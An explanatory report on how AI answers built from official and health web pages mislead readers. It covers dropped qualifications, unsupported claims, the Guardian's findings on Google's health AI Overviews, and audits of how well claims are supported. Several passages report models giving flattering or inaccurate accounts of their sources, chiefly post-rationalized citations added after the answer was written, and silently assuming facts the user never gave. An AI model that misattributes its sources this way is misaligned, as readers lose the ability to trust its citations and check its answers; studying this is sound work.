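# How AI answers built from government and health web pages can mislead readers

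## How an AI answer is made from an official page

People increasingly ask AI systems whether they qualify for a benefit, when a tax payment is due or what a symptom might mean. A large language model, which is a program that learned to write from vast amounts of existing writing, generates a new answer a few paragraphs long. The model often works from a source page, the official or clinical web page where a government department or health service has set out the rule or advice. The most widely seen answers of this kind are probably AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. More than 2 billion people encounter them, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that many of those people may not realise a machine wrote the text.

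People have good reason to ask an AI, which answers within seconds and in plain language. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model can suit its wording to the reader's language, schooling or accessibility needs, and can take account of circumstances the person has mentioned. An official page gives every reader the same text. But the AI's answer is a rewrite of the page, and errors in it can go unnoticed. Someone wrongly told that she doesn't qualify may never apply, so she has no refusal to appeal against.

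### Why official pages are hard to shorten

A page about a benefit has to serve every kind of reader, so much of it consists of qualifications (conditions, exceptions, limits and warnings) that determine when a statement holds or to whom it applies. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021) give a rough idea of how much in *ConditionalQA*. They took 652 documents from the UK government's website and asked UK residents to write questions after seeing only the contents list and the opening section. Trained annotators then read the full documents to find the answers. Of the 3,278 answerable questions, 803 (about a quarter) had an answer that held only under a condition the asker had not mentioned.

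In one example, Ann, whose husband has died of cancer, asks whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment. As his partner, she meets the rule on relationship to the deceased. The answer is yes, provided she is arranging a funeral in the UK, but it may be no if another close relative of his is in work. A simple "yes" would be right for many widows but not all.

The figure of a quarter is approximate because Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found faulty reference answers in the set, though they don't estimate how many. One of the documents they checked covers grievance meetings at work. A colleague or trade union representative can accompany the worker, and a relative may be able to come too, depending on the employer's HR procedure. Without the clause about HR, the sentence reads better, but a worker could bring her sister to the meeting and find that the employer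 doesn't allow it.

Where a rule appears in a document also matters. Sun and colleagues observe that most sentences on Wikipedia stand on their own, while on policy pages a sentence in one section often depends on a rule in another. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) gives the example of a 21-page Danish guideline on grants for students with disabilities. According to page 14, applicants who ignore a request for more information and don't ask for an extension will probably be rejected. A summary of "how to apply" could easily leave that out, though for some applicants it is the most important information in the document.

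### From the question to the screen

Google outlines how it produces its search summaries in its guidance for website owners. A model turns the user's question into several related searches, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". The search system fetches pages from Google's index, a model writes an answer from them, and the user sees the answer with links. Other products that search the web follow broadly the same steps, and information can be lost at each one.

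An AI answer starts with the user's question, and people leave things out. A person who doesn't know that savings affect a benefit won't mention her savings, though a human adviser would ask about them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which models given deliberately incomplete requests silently assumed a value for the missing fact and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. A model can instead decline to answer, which is called abstention, or ask the user for the missing fact. Models can also answer a related but different question, and *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) records cases of this in scholarly question answering. With public services, a model might search for the national scheme when the user asked about a regional one.

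The next step is retrieval, in which the system fetches pages or passages and gives them to the model before it writes. Sometimes the system can't reach the right page. *RADAR* (2026), a study of government portals, reports that some countries with a strong record in digital services score poorly on access for AI systems, because complicated site architecture stops automated visitors without affecting human ones. The retrieved text may also be out of date. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the search engine may take from several days to several months to revisit a page, so a model may be working from text that the department has since changed. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that chance also has a large effect on whether a given source appears in any one run of the same query. The model may also draw on sources that the reader would not have found in an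 ordinary search. In the data of Xu and colleagues, nearly 30% of the web domains that AI Overviews cited were absent from the first page of ordinary results.

Many systems then cut what they have found into passages. In a typical setup, described in *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) and built for regulatory documents, the passages are 500 to 800 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The software ranks them against the question and gives the best ones to the model. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) notes that cutting removes context a reader needs to interpret the passage. An exception under its own heading may end up in a different passage from the rule, match the question's wording badly and never reach the model. Engineers often let neighbouring passages overlap, but that only helps when the exception is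 close to the cut. As *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026) explains, matching by similarity of meaning handles time poorly, so a superseded passage can rank as high as the current one unless the system also stores when each was published.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much this affects AI Overviews. Google tells site owners that they don't need to break pages into pieces and that its systems can pick out the relevant part. An ordinary service page would often fit whole into a current model's input.

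The model then writes the answer, and it can drop a qualification that is in the source text. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes software that turns policy documents into machine-readable rules, a stricter kind of rewriting, and lists the recurring errors. The software softened or dropped qualifiers, missed conditions outside the extracted passage, and blurred the differences between "may", "should" and "shall".

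A model can quote a rule correctly and then misapply it. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, gave GPT-5.4 the Australian government's page on the Child Care Subsidy. Under the rule, a child at secondary school may still qualify if they need supervision and are either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. The model reproduced this rule, then chose "aged 13–18 years and needs supervision" as a correct option. That answer would wrongly suggest to a parent that a 15-year-old without a disability could qualify. Such misreadings made up only 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's wrong answers. But the test was multiple choice and often listed the exceptions among the options, so it could not detect whether a model would leave an exception out of an answer it wrote itself.

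The links in an AI answer may not show where its text came from. A model can write its answer first and then look for a passage that seems to fit, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan tested for this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). They had a model answer questions from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and ran the question again with the original source still available. The citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in about 3% on a set based on other web pages. The model was a small open one, so the rates are weak evidence about Google's system. Google does say, though, that its models identify further supporting pages while they are generating the response, so some links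 may have played no part in the writing.

The last step is displaying the answer. Google's results page hides the end of long AI Overviews behind a "Show more" button, which Xu and colleagues had to program their software to click. A qualification in the final paragraph can therefore be included in the answer but stay hidden unless the reader clicks the button.

### Memory, the open web, or official pages only

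Not every system goes through all these steps. Sometimes the model answers from its training alone, without fetching a page. Its training may have included the official page, but perhaps in an old version, and it has no page to check its answer against. Other systems, such as AI Overviews, search the open web and may mix the department's page with a newspaper's or a law firm's. Others, such as the UK government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, restrict the model to official pages.

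Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write questions from 576 public-sector pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. They kept the 4,097 questions that two human reviewers both accepted, and used them to test ten models from late 2025 and early 2026. Models that could search as they saw fit scored on average 10.0 percentage points higher than the same models answering from memory. Giving the models the top three results from a single automatic search raised scores by less than one point. The best model answered 78.3% of the questions correctly. Five volunteers with a search engine and no time limit averaged 92.7% on a sample of the same questions.

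Models with a search tool don't always use it. Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of the questions and answered the rest from memory. Liu and colleagues reran every failed question with the correct page supplied. In 34.5% of the failures the model had not searched, and in 37.6% it had searched but missed the right page; in both groups it answered correctly once it had the page. This is a decent argument for restricting systems to official pages, since most of the errors came from not having the right text. However, a restricted system can still lose a qualification when it cuts the text or writes the answer, and the restriction gives that answer more authority.

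### The ways an answer can mislead

The steps produce different kinds of error, and Ann's funeral payment can serve to illustrate them.

- A dropped qualification is one that is on the source page and missing from the answer. Ann reads "yes" and nothing about relatives in work.
- An unsupported claim is a statement that the cited pages do not contain or that they contradict, such as a deadline the model made up.
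- Misattribution means crediting a statement to a source that did not make it, for instance putting a charity's advice under the department's name.
- An outdated fact was correct once. Last year's payment rate is the obvious case.
- An answer can also look like the official body's own words, through its tone or the links beside it, although nobody at that body wrote or approved it.

These overlap. An outdated fact may have perfect support from an outdated page.

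Omissions also differ in how much harm they do. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) grades lost conditions and counterevidence on a five-point scale, from reasonable compression at 1 to fundamentally misleading at 5. A 3 means that an important qualification is missing but the main point still holds once it is restored. Omissions alone can earn a 5, even if the text never contradicts its source. Such a scale is awkward to apply to official pages because the grade depends on the reader. Leaving out an exception is harmless for most people, but the exception determines the answer for anyone it covers.

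### Supported, complete and true

Researchers usually check an answer by splitting it into atomic claims, single factual statements that they can compare with the source one at a time. Two fractions then describe the result:

Precision = claims in the answer that the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

Coverage = relevant source facts that reach the answer ÷ all relevant facts in the source

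In an invented example, a page about a winter heating grant contains five relevant facts. The grant is £200 a year, it is for people aged 66 or over, and the deadline for claims is 31 March. People living in care homes can't get it, and neither can people who moved to the country within the past year. The AI answer reads: "The heating grant pays £200 a year to people aged 66 or over. Claim by 31 March."

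The answer makes three claims, all correct, so its precision is 3 out of 3. Its coverage is 3 out of 5 because it leaves out both exceptions. A 70-year-old in a care home could find support on the page for every sentence and still expect £200 they won't get. A model can even raise its precision by leaving out claims it might get wrong.

Automatic checkers often measure only precision. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reprints the instructions for a checker that a developer used in production on AI-written clinical notes. The instructions told the model not to flag information in the consultation transcript that was missing from the note. A checker with these instructions would pass the heating answer. Coverage is harder to check automatically because someone first has to decide which facts are relevant, and that depends on who is asking.

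Both fractions measure faithfulness, which is the agreement between an answer and its source page. They don't measure whether the answer is true. If the grant rose to £250 last week and the page still has the old figure, an answer that repeats the old figure is faithful but false. An answer of £250 would be unfaithful because it contradicts the page, even though it is correct.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,611 health questions through Google in September 2026 and scored the AI Overviews both against their cited pages and against criteria written by physicians. The two scores had essentially no relation (a correlation of 0.01), and AI Overviews that cited nothing did about as well on the physicians' criteria as those that cited sources. The cited pages may have been out of date, or the model may have relied on its training, or it may have found links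 to fit an answer it had already produced; the study's results don't show which. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. This resembles the gap between precision and coverage, although the physicians' criteria listed what a good reply should contain, not what the cited pages contained. The criteria were also written for somewhat longer chatbot replies, so short summaries were bound to lose points.

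When an AI answer about a fee or a filing deadline matches the official page, that is a fairly good sign that the answer is correct, because the department that publishes the rule usually also applies it. The match is a weaker sign for medical answers, because a health page is one account of evidence that keeps changing.

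## Google's health summaries and the Guardian investigation

On 2 January 2026 the Guardian, a British newspaper, reported that false and misleading health information in Google's AI Overviews was putting people at risk of harm. The newspaper's examples included answers about cancer, liver disease and mental health, and experts who read them called some "really dangerous". Patient Safety Learning (2026), a UK charity, shared the story with people who work in healthcare.

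Google objected that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots. As far as its clinicians could tell, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. The objection has some merit, because a screenshot could miss a qualification that appears only after a click on "Show more", but a reader who doesn't click could miss it too.

Three of the examples can be set beside what health bodies currently tell patients, and they turn out to be different kinds of mistake.

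### Avoiding high-fat food with pancreatic cancer

One AI Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts told the Guardian that this was the exact opposite of the right advice and might increase patients' risk of dying. The newspaper repeated the criticism in a feature of 24 January, which Digitpatrox reposted as *How the ‘confident authority’ of Google AI Overviews*.

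The danger comes from the disease's effect on digestion. A healthy pancreas makes enzymes that break down food, including one for fat. A tumour or an operation can cut off the supply, so the patient absorbs less fat, loses weight and may have diarrhoea. Eating less fat can ease the symptoms, but it also cuts calories for someone who may already be getting too few. Patients can instead keep eating fat and take replacement enzymes with it. *Diet and Nutrition*, a booklet from the US pancreatic cancer charity PanCAN, warns that weight loss and malnutrition can affect whether a patient can have treatment and how well it works.

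The AI Overview was wrong by the standard of British advice. Pancreatic Cancer UK says in *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?*, updated in May 2026, that there are no foods patients should avoid because of the disease. It advises those who have lost weight to avoid low-fat and "diet" products, cook with full-fat milk or butter, and take more enzymes with fattier meals. Cambridge University Hospitals, in *Pancreatic cancer nutrition activity and improving the way you feel*, also tells patients who can manage only small portions to buy full-fat foods.

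American advice is more mixed. Blood Cancer United's *How do I make the best food choices throughout cancer treatment?* tells people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fried, greasy and fatty foods, but recommends olive oil, avocados and nuts. UCLA Health's *People diagnosed with pancreatic cancer face added challenge* lists high-fat meats and cheeses among the foods to avoid. PanCAN suggests lean meat and low-fat dairy, but also nuts and avocados for their calories. The American Institute for Cancer Research says that some patients need to avoid excess fat because they lack enzymes, and that replacement enzymes often resolve the symptoms.

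For a British patient, then, the advice was plainly wrong and risky. It could still have been a faithful summary of a reputable American page, and anyone who checked it only against a page like Blood Cancer United's would have found support for it. Compared with the American Institute's version, it looks more like a summary that dropped a qualification, since it gives all patients advice meant for some and leaves out the enzymes.

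### "Normal" liver blood tests

The second example was the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The AI Overview gave a mass of numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age, according to a Guardian report of 11 January (republished by the Irish Examiner as *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*). Experts feared that people with serious liver disease would compare their results with these numbers, conclude that they were healthy and skip a follow-up appointment.

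The threshold for an abnormal liver test result can depend on the patient's sex. One of the tests measures ALT, an enzyme doctors use as a sign of damage to liver cells. In Somerset NHS Foundation Trust's *Abnormal Liver Function Tests (LFTs) in asymptomatic patient* (2025), a flowchart for doctors, ALT counts as raised above 35 units per litre for women and above 50 for men. If an AI Overview gave a single upper limit of 50, a woman with a result of 45 would think it normal, while a doctor following the flowchart would investigate.

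Normal ranges can also vary between laboratories. The NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service, in *Assessing liver function and interpreting liver blood tests*, tells clinicians to check the local laboratory's range because the range for some tests depends on the measurement method. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, complained that AI Overviews presented the tests in bold, making it easy for readers to miss that the numbers might not be the right ones for their test.

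Even a correct range tailored to the reader would leave a bigger problem, because people with a serious liver condition can also get normal results. The British Liver Trust tells patients this, while saying that a normal result is a good sign. *Abnormal liver function tests (LFTs) in asymptomatic patient in primary care*, a Right Decisions guideline for NHS doctors in Scotland, likewise warns that considerable liver injury may be present when ALT is normal. Hebditch said the AI Overviews gave no such warning, which is probably the most important information on the subject for a worried reader.

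Of the three cases, this one most clearly drops a qualification. Google told The Independent, for *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that the information was "not inaccurate" in many instances and was supported by high-quality websites. That may well be true of the liver figures, but Google's reply addresses their precision, and the charity had complained about coverage. A list can contain only correct numbers and still leave out what a patient needs to interpret them.

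Some of the critics' demands are hard for a short summary to meet. The Scottish guideline notes that ALT varies with age, sex, race, body mass index, illness and exercise, but Somerset sets separate limits only for men and women. The Specialist Pharmacy Service gives a single range for bilirubin, a pigment in bile, with no breakdown. An AI Overview without figures for each ethnic group omits something that these NHS pages also omit. The missing warning about false reassurance is harder to excuse.

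### A Pap test for vaginal cancer

In the third example, an AI Overview listed the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. In a Pap test, also called a smear, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and vagina for a laboratory to examine under a microscope. Experts called the information "completely wrong" and feared it could lead people to dismiss genuine symptoms. A woman with unusual bleeding might assume her last clear smear had ruled out vaginal cancer.

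British sources largely support the experts. Cancer Research UK's *Diagnosing vaginal cancer* explains that cervical screening does not screen for vaginal cancer and that no test can detect the disease at an early stage, although the nurse also examines the vagina during the screening appointment and may notice changes. The NHS's *Main test for vaginal cancer (colposcopy)* describes the main test as an examination of the vagina and cervix through a microscope, during which a nurse may take a small tissue sample (biopsy). The page does not list the Pap test.

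"Completely wrong" is too strong, because official sources elsewhere do list the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The US government's National Cancer Institute includes it among the diagnostic tests in *Vaginal Cancer Treatment (PDQ®)* and notes that a routine pelvic exam and Pap test may find the cancer. The American Cancer Society also includes it in *Tests for Vaginal Cancer*, revised in October 2026. In Australia, Cancer Council Victoria lists a cervical screening test as one of the main tests for vaginal cancer.

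The disagreement is partly about what "test" means. Screening looks for disease in people who have no symptoms, and Cancer Research UK is right that nobody should rely on a Pap test to screen for vaginal cancer. A doctor investigating symptoms may still use one, along with other tests. The American Cancer Society adds that only a biopsy can show whether an abnormal area is cancer. Without that qualification, a clear Pap test could falsely reassure a reader, so the AI Overview's mention of the test is better described as incomplete than as plainly wrong. A difference between countries also affected this AI Overview, as it had the one about diet.

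### What Google removed, and where it put the warning

By 11 January Google had removed the AI Overviews for two searches, the question about liver blood tests and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed two days later that neither search produced one. Google wouldn't comment on individual removals, but said that when AI Overviews "miss some context" it works on broad improvements and takes action under its policies.

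The Guardian then searched for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", where "lft" stands for liver function test, and AI Overviews appeared again. Google said it was reviewing these as well. Hebditch welcomed the removals but described the approach as "nit-picking a single search result" while the larger problem remained. The criticism is fair because patients phrase the same question in many ways, and blocking two phrasings protects only the people who use them.

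Google kept the summaries about cancer and mental health that the experts had criticised, saying that they linked to well-known and reputable sources and told people when it was important to seek expert advice. Linking to reputable sources does little to show that the pancreatic cancer advice is right, because such sources conflict, and a patient who follows the wrong advice may lose more weight.

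The sources are also open to question. The Guardian's feature of 24 January described a study of more than 50,000 health searches in Germany, in which AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any other site. Anyone can publish videos there, but hospitals and doctors do too, so the citations alone don't show that the answers were wrong. Athena Lamnisos, who runs the cancer charity the Eve Appeal, said people could get a different answer depending on when they searched, even though the science hadn't changed. Google replied that the links change according to what is most relevant, helpful and timely for a given search.

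In February, the Guardian examined Google's second reason. It reported that Google's standard notice, which tells readers to consult a professional and warns that AI can make mistakes, did not appear in the part of a health summary that readers saw first. To find it, they had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the text, where the notice was in smaller, lighter type. Google replied that AI Overviews often recommend seeking medical attention within the summary text when appropriate.

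A more prominent notice might have sent the woman with the ALT result of 45 back to her doctor. It would have helped the patient with pancreatic cancer less, because she already has doctors, and a general reminder to consult them would give her no reason to doubt specific advice about butter.

### An audit of baby care and pregnancy questions

The Guardian's examples show that Google gave people health summaries with serious faults, but not how often this happened, because a newspaper looking for bad answers publishes the ones it finds. Google responded that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews on topics like health are accurate, but that claim is also hard to assess without the figures behind it.

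To estimate how often Google's summaries give bad answers, researchers need a sample of questions that weren't chosen because their answers were bad. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) started with 10.4 million Bing searches. They picked out questions about baby care or pregnancy and sampled 1,037 of them across types such as "when", "how to" and "why". They then took 157 yes-or-no questions and wrote each in three ways, for example "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?", which brought the total to 1,508 questions.

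On 8 and 9 April 2025, nine months before the Guardian's first report, their software entered all the questions into Google from a New York address without logging in. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of them. Of these Overviews, 96.6% were highly relevant to the question, so few of them answered the wrong question.

Hu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with featured snippets because they had no set of correct answers to mark against. A featured snippet is an older Google feature that displays a passage copied from a single web page in a box near the top of the results. Both appeared together on 322 results pages. Annotators read each pair once in full and once looking only at the words Google had highlighted, to imitate a reader in a hurry.

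| Type of inconsistency | Full answers | Highlighted text only | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 1.8% | 2.6% | Feta in pregnancy: unsafe in one box, safe in the other |
| Different numbers | 18.7% | 23.2% | Baby acne: clears in weeks or months, or in days to a couple of weeks |
| Other mismatch, such as a missing condition | 11.8% | 14.9% | Alka-Seltzer in pregnancy: avoid, or avoid unless prescribed |
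| All types | 32.3% | 40.7% | |

About a third of the pairs were inconsistent, but only about six of the 322 contradicted each other outright. Some of the other mismatches are mild. In one, the AI Overview gave about six months as the age for starting cereal, while the snippet listed cereal among the foods a child can eat by seven or eight months, and a parent could accept both. The three annotators agreed less closely about consistency than about anything else they labelled, although Hu and colleagues considered the agreement good enough to use.

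When the AI Overview and the snippet are inconsistent, either or both may be at fault. On whether babies can sleep with a dummy, the AI Overview answered that it is generally safe, while the snippet added that breastfed babies should wait until they are at least three to four weeks old and feeding well. On ice cream in pregnancy, the AI Overview specified pasteurised milk and no raw egg, but the snippet, copied from a web page, included neither condition. On feta, both needed the qualification that the danger is in cheese made from unpasteurised milk, which can carry *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage.

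Highlighting can leave out a qualification that the full answer contains. For a question about eating brie while pregnant, Google highlighted the description of mould-ripened soft cheeses but not the words "should avoid" before it. Someone glancing at the screen could mistake the highlighted phrase for a list of permitted cheeses.

Hu and colleagues also found that 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of featured snippets contained a safeguard, their term for any suggestion that the reader consult a health professional. This seems at odds with Google's claim that its summaries tell people when expert advice is important. However, many questions about babies don't call for a doctor, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which ones do. Firm advice to see a professional was more common for the questions written in three ways, many of which asked directly about safety.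 It appeared in 13% to 21% of AI Overviews for these questions, depending on the wording, compared with at most 9% for any type of question in the main sample. Google's system seems to respond to risk to some extent, but about four in five answers even in this group had no firm advice to see a professional.

The searches also found 157 AI Overviews that Google had included in the code of the results page but hidden from the user. Only 31% of these were consistent with the featured snippet beside them, compared with 67% of the visible ones, and many contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material. So Google was already withholding individual answers in April 2025, and its filter was catching some of the bad ones. The liver summaries got through a similar filter, or one that had changed by then, perhaps because nothing in a list of correct numbers looks objectionable.

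Although the searches came from New York, the NHS website supplied 10.5% of the links to health sites in the AI Overviews, second only to Healthline, a commercial publisher. British patients may well get American pages too. This bears on the disputes about diet and Pap tests, because a summary could combine advice from two health systems without making clear which applies to the reader.

The audit covers two days, one country and one subject. It measures agreement between two boxes on a screen, so it does not provide an error rate. That would require checking the answers against their sources, as a later audit did for 98,020 claims.

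Google still shows AI Overviews for health questions. Agnoli and colleagues collected them in September 2026, eight months after the removals, and the overviews' low completeness scores point to the same weakness the British Liver Trust complained about in January.

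## An audit of 98,020 claims in Google's AI Overviews

Google says its AI Overviews draw on top web results and generally don't invent things in the way other AI products might. Xu and colleagues tested this by collecting 7,583 of the summaries, splitting them into individual claims and looking for each claim in the pages Google cited. About one claim in nine lacked proper support. The audit provides an error rate, which the Guardian's examples couldn't, but it measures only what the summaries add to their sources, not the conditions they leave out.

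### Collecting the summaries

The searches came from Google Trends, Google's public list of popular or fast-rising searches. Each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, software collected the trending searches for the United States in 19 topics and entered them into Google from a server in Virginia. It opened a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches couldn't affect the results. Of 55,393 searches, 13.7% produced an AI Overview.

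AI Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. They appeared for 34 of the 35 trending searches that began with "can", a word many people would use to start a question about whether they are eligible for a benefit.

AI Overviews appeared for 26.6% of health searches and 9.6% of law and government searches. Xu and colleagues think the second figure fits Google's stated policy of caution on sensitive topics. It may have more to do with the sample, because people whose searches trend under "law and government" are probably following the news, and few of them will be asking how to claim a pension. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* reports AI Overviews for 8.1% of trending searches but 51.5% of a more representative set. Agnoli and colleagues entered health questions that physicians and developers use to test chatbots, and 96.4% produced an AI Overview.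 Someone with a real question about health or benefits is likely to see an AI Overview far more often than the audit found for those topics.

### Splitting and labelling the claims

Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, split the summaries into claims and checked them. For example, it split a short AI Overview about the 2026 NFL draft, where American football teams pick new players, into 13 claims. These included that the first round would begin on Thursday night and that ABC would broadcast the draft. The median across all the summaries was 12 claims.

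The model then received the claims and the text of every cited page the software could read, and gave each claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A cited page reports the same. |
| Vague | The pages support the claim only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. The pages give the date, but that end time only for 2025. |
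| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024. One page has 2023, another 2024. |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. A cited page explains that it loops around without entering orbit. |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS. The pages name other sellers. |

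Xu and colleagues count Clear and Vague claims, 89.0% of the total, as consistent with the cited pages. They count claims with the other three labels, the remaining 11.0%, as unsupported.

This division favors Google in some ways. The Oscars claim passed even though its end time came from the previous year's ceremony, so an AI Overview that presented last year's benefit rate as this year's might pass too. If Vague claims counted as failures, the failure rate would be 15.4%. The model could also find support for a claim on any of the cited pages, not just the one Google had linked beside it, so crediting a fact to the wrong cited page would not count against a summary.

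Human annotators checked both stages of the model's work. Two of them reviewed 1,379 claims the model had extracted from 100 AI Overviews and found only 24 faulty. But the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six. In the NFL example, it extracted no claim that ESPN would broadcast the draft, although the summary names ESPN first among the channels.

For the second stage, the annotators labelled 100 claims themselves, 20 for each label the model had given. After settling their few disagreements, they agreed with the model on 98 and found it too lenient on the other two. This is good evidence that the claims the model rejected lacked support in the text it received. The evidence about the 87,204 claims it accepted is weaker, because the annotators checked only 40 of those and disagreed with the label on two.

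### What the 11% consists of

Claims that appeared on none of the cited pages outnumbered contradicted ones by 2.6 to 1. A claim missing from the cited pages may still be true. Coachella tickets may well be on sale at AXS, and Google's model could have learned this in training or from a page that Google didn't list. A contradicted claim is more serious because the summary offers the reader a source that conflicts with it. Few readers are likely to discover the conflict, since AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% in a field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite.

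Health had the highest share of consistent claims, at 94.8%, followed by politics at 93.7% and science at 91.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter rules where mistakes can do more harm. However, the health figure comes from only 74 AI Overviews, all answering trending searches. If they were of average length, they contained roughly 950 claims.

Agnoli and colleagues analyzed 3,474 health summaries and got a far worse result. They estimated that cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with a citation, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

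The difficulty of their questions explains little of this gap. Before they corrected for their checking software's errors, the support rate was 52.2% for the simplest questions and 46.3% for the most complex. The checking method probably matters more. Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with the pages cited for that statement, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the summary cited. The two teams also used different checkers, and a whole statement is easier to fault than a single atomic claim. The 94.8% is best treated as the result of a lenient test on a small sample, and it doesn't mean that a patient can trust 19 out of 20 claims in a health summary.

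### Errors come in clusters

A reader sees a whole summary, so it matters how the unsupported claims are spread. Suppose every AI Overview had 12 claims and each claim had an 11% chance of being unsupported, regardless of the others. The chance that all 12 had support would be:

0.89¹² ≈ 0.25

Of the 7,491 AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues could check, 3,141 (41.9%) had no unsupported claims. The other 4,350 had about 2.5 each on average. If unsupported claims were spread randomly, only about a quarter of the Overviews would have none, so the errors are concentrated in fewer Overviews than chance would predict.

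In 205 summaries, fewer than half the claims had support, and in 64 of those, none did. If errors fell at random, a collection of 7,491 summaries with 12 claims each would probably contain at most one with fewer than half its claims supported. Differences in length explain part of this, though probably not all. A summary with three claims can easily have no errors, and needs only two to fall below half.

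The way an AI Overview is produced could explain the clustering. If the search system fetches the wrong page, or the model writes mostly from its training data, many claims in the same summary will lack support. The audit itself may also have caused some of the clustering, because a summary based on a page the software couldn't read would appear to have no support. Either way, a reader who finds one claim that doesn't match the links has good reason to doubt the rest of the summary.

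Oumi, a company that makes a claim-checking model, found a similar figure using questions with known answers. About 91% of the AI Overviews it could assess from Google's Gemini 3 model gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their cited pages. Gemini 3 gave more correct answers than Gemini 2, but the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

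### Why the true rate could be lower

Some of the claims that failed were supported by sources the software couldn't access. It didn't read social media or video sites, which supplied 14.2% of the links, and it didn't try to get past paywalls. If an AI Overview accurately summarised a YouTube video, the model could have labelled every claim in the overview Omitted.

To estimate how much the unread pages might matter, Xu and colleagues counted 5,658 contradicted or missing claims in summaries that cited at least one social media page. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%, which the researchers treat as a lower bound.

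That assumption is too generous under the paper's labels. When a news page contradicts a claim and a video supports it, the sources conflict, so the claim should move from Incorrect to Ambiguous and still count as unsupported. Only the missing claims could become consistent, and removing only those gives a lower bound of about 6.7%.

Fast-changing pages also lowered the share of claims that counted as consistent. Google takes temperatures and similar figures from live data feeds, but the audit's software often reached the cited weather page hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. Only 48.2% of claims under "climate", a topic made up largely of weather forecasts, counted as consistent. Searches about school closings similarly lowered the figure for jobs and education to 76.9%; it would have been 87.7% without them.

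This has little effect on the overall result. Only 128 of the AI Overviews were about climate, so excluding them would lower the 11.0% to roughly 10.3%, assuming they were of average length. Because the pages change, Xu and colleagues call 9.6%, the combined rate of missing and contradicted claims, a conservative ceiling on how often AI Overviews are actually unfaithful. "Ceiling" is too strong, because the model that produced the figure missed one fact in six and tended to be lenient when it erred.

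It is harder to judge whether these rates apply to health or benefits questions, because sport made up 51% of the searches and health 0.5%. The answer to a benefits question depends on who is asking, unlike the date of the NFL draft, so most of the summaries in the audit had few conditions to leave out. Official pages also change less often than sports news, which might make unsupported claims rarer in summaries of them.

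An average rate is also a poor guide to any particular answer, because the answers keep changing. Xu and colleagues compared successive AI Overviews for searches that trended on more than one date. The text was identical in 0.06% of cases and the set of links in 0.24%. Some of this change is to be expected because news moves quickly, but a summary someone checked on Monday may have different wording and sources on Tuesday.

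### A dropped qualification passes the test

The audit labels a claim "Omitted" when it appears in an AI Overview but is missing from the cited pages. It has no label for a qualification on the pages that the Overview drops. Xu and colleagues had a model look for each Overview's claims on the cited pages, but the model didn't check whether the Overview included the pages' conditions.

The answer about the invented heating grant would therefore pass, even though it left out both exceptions. All three of its claims would be Clear, so it would count among the 41.9% of AI Overviews with full support.

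One of the worked examples in the model's instructions makes such a result more likely. It rates as Clear a claim that the Tesla Model 3 starts at $38,990 in the United States, although the source gives this as the base price of the rear-wheel-drive version. That is harmless if the rear-wheel-drive version is the cheapest. But a model that follows the example might also rate "the grant is £200" as Clear when the page has "£200 for people aged 66 or over".

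The model that split the summaries was also instructed to skip advice and recommendations to the reader. The 94.8% figure therefore largely excludes these sentences, which may be the ones that matter most in a health summary.

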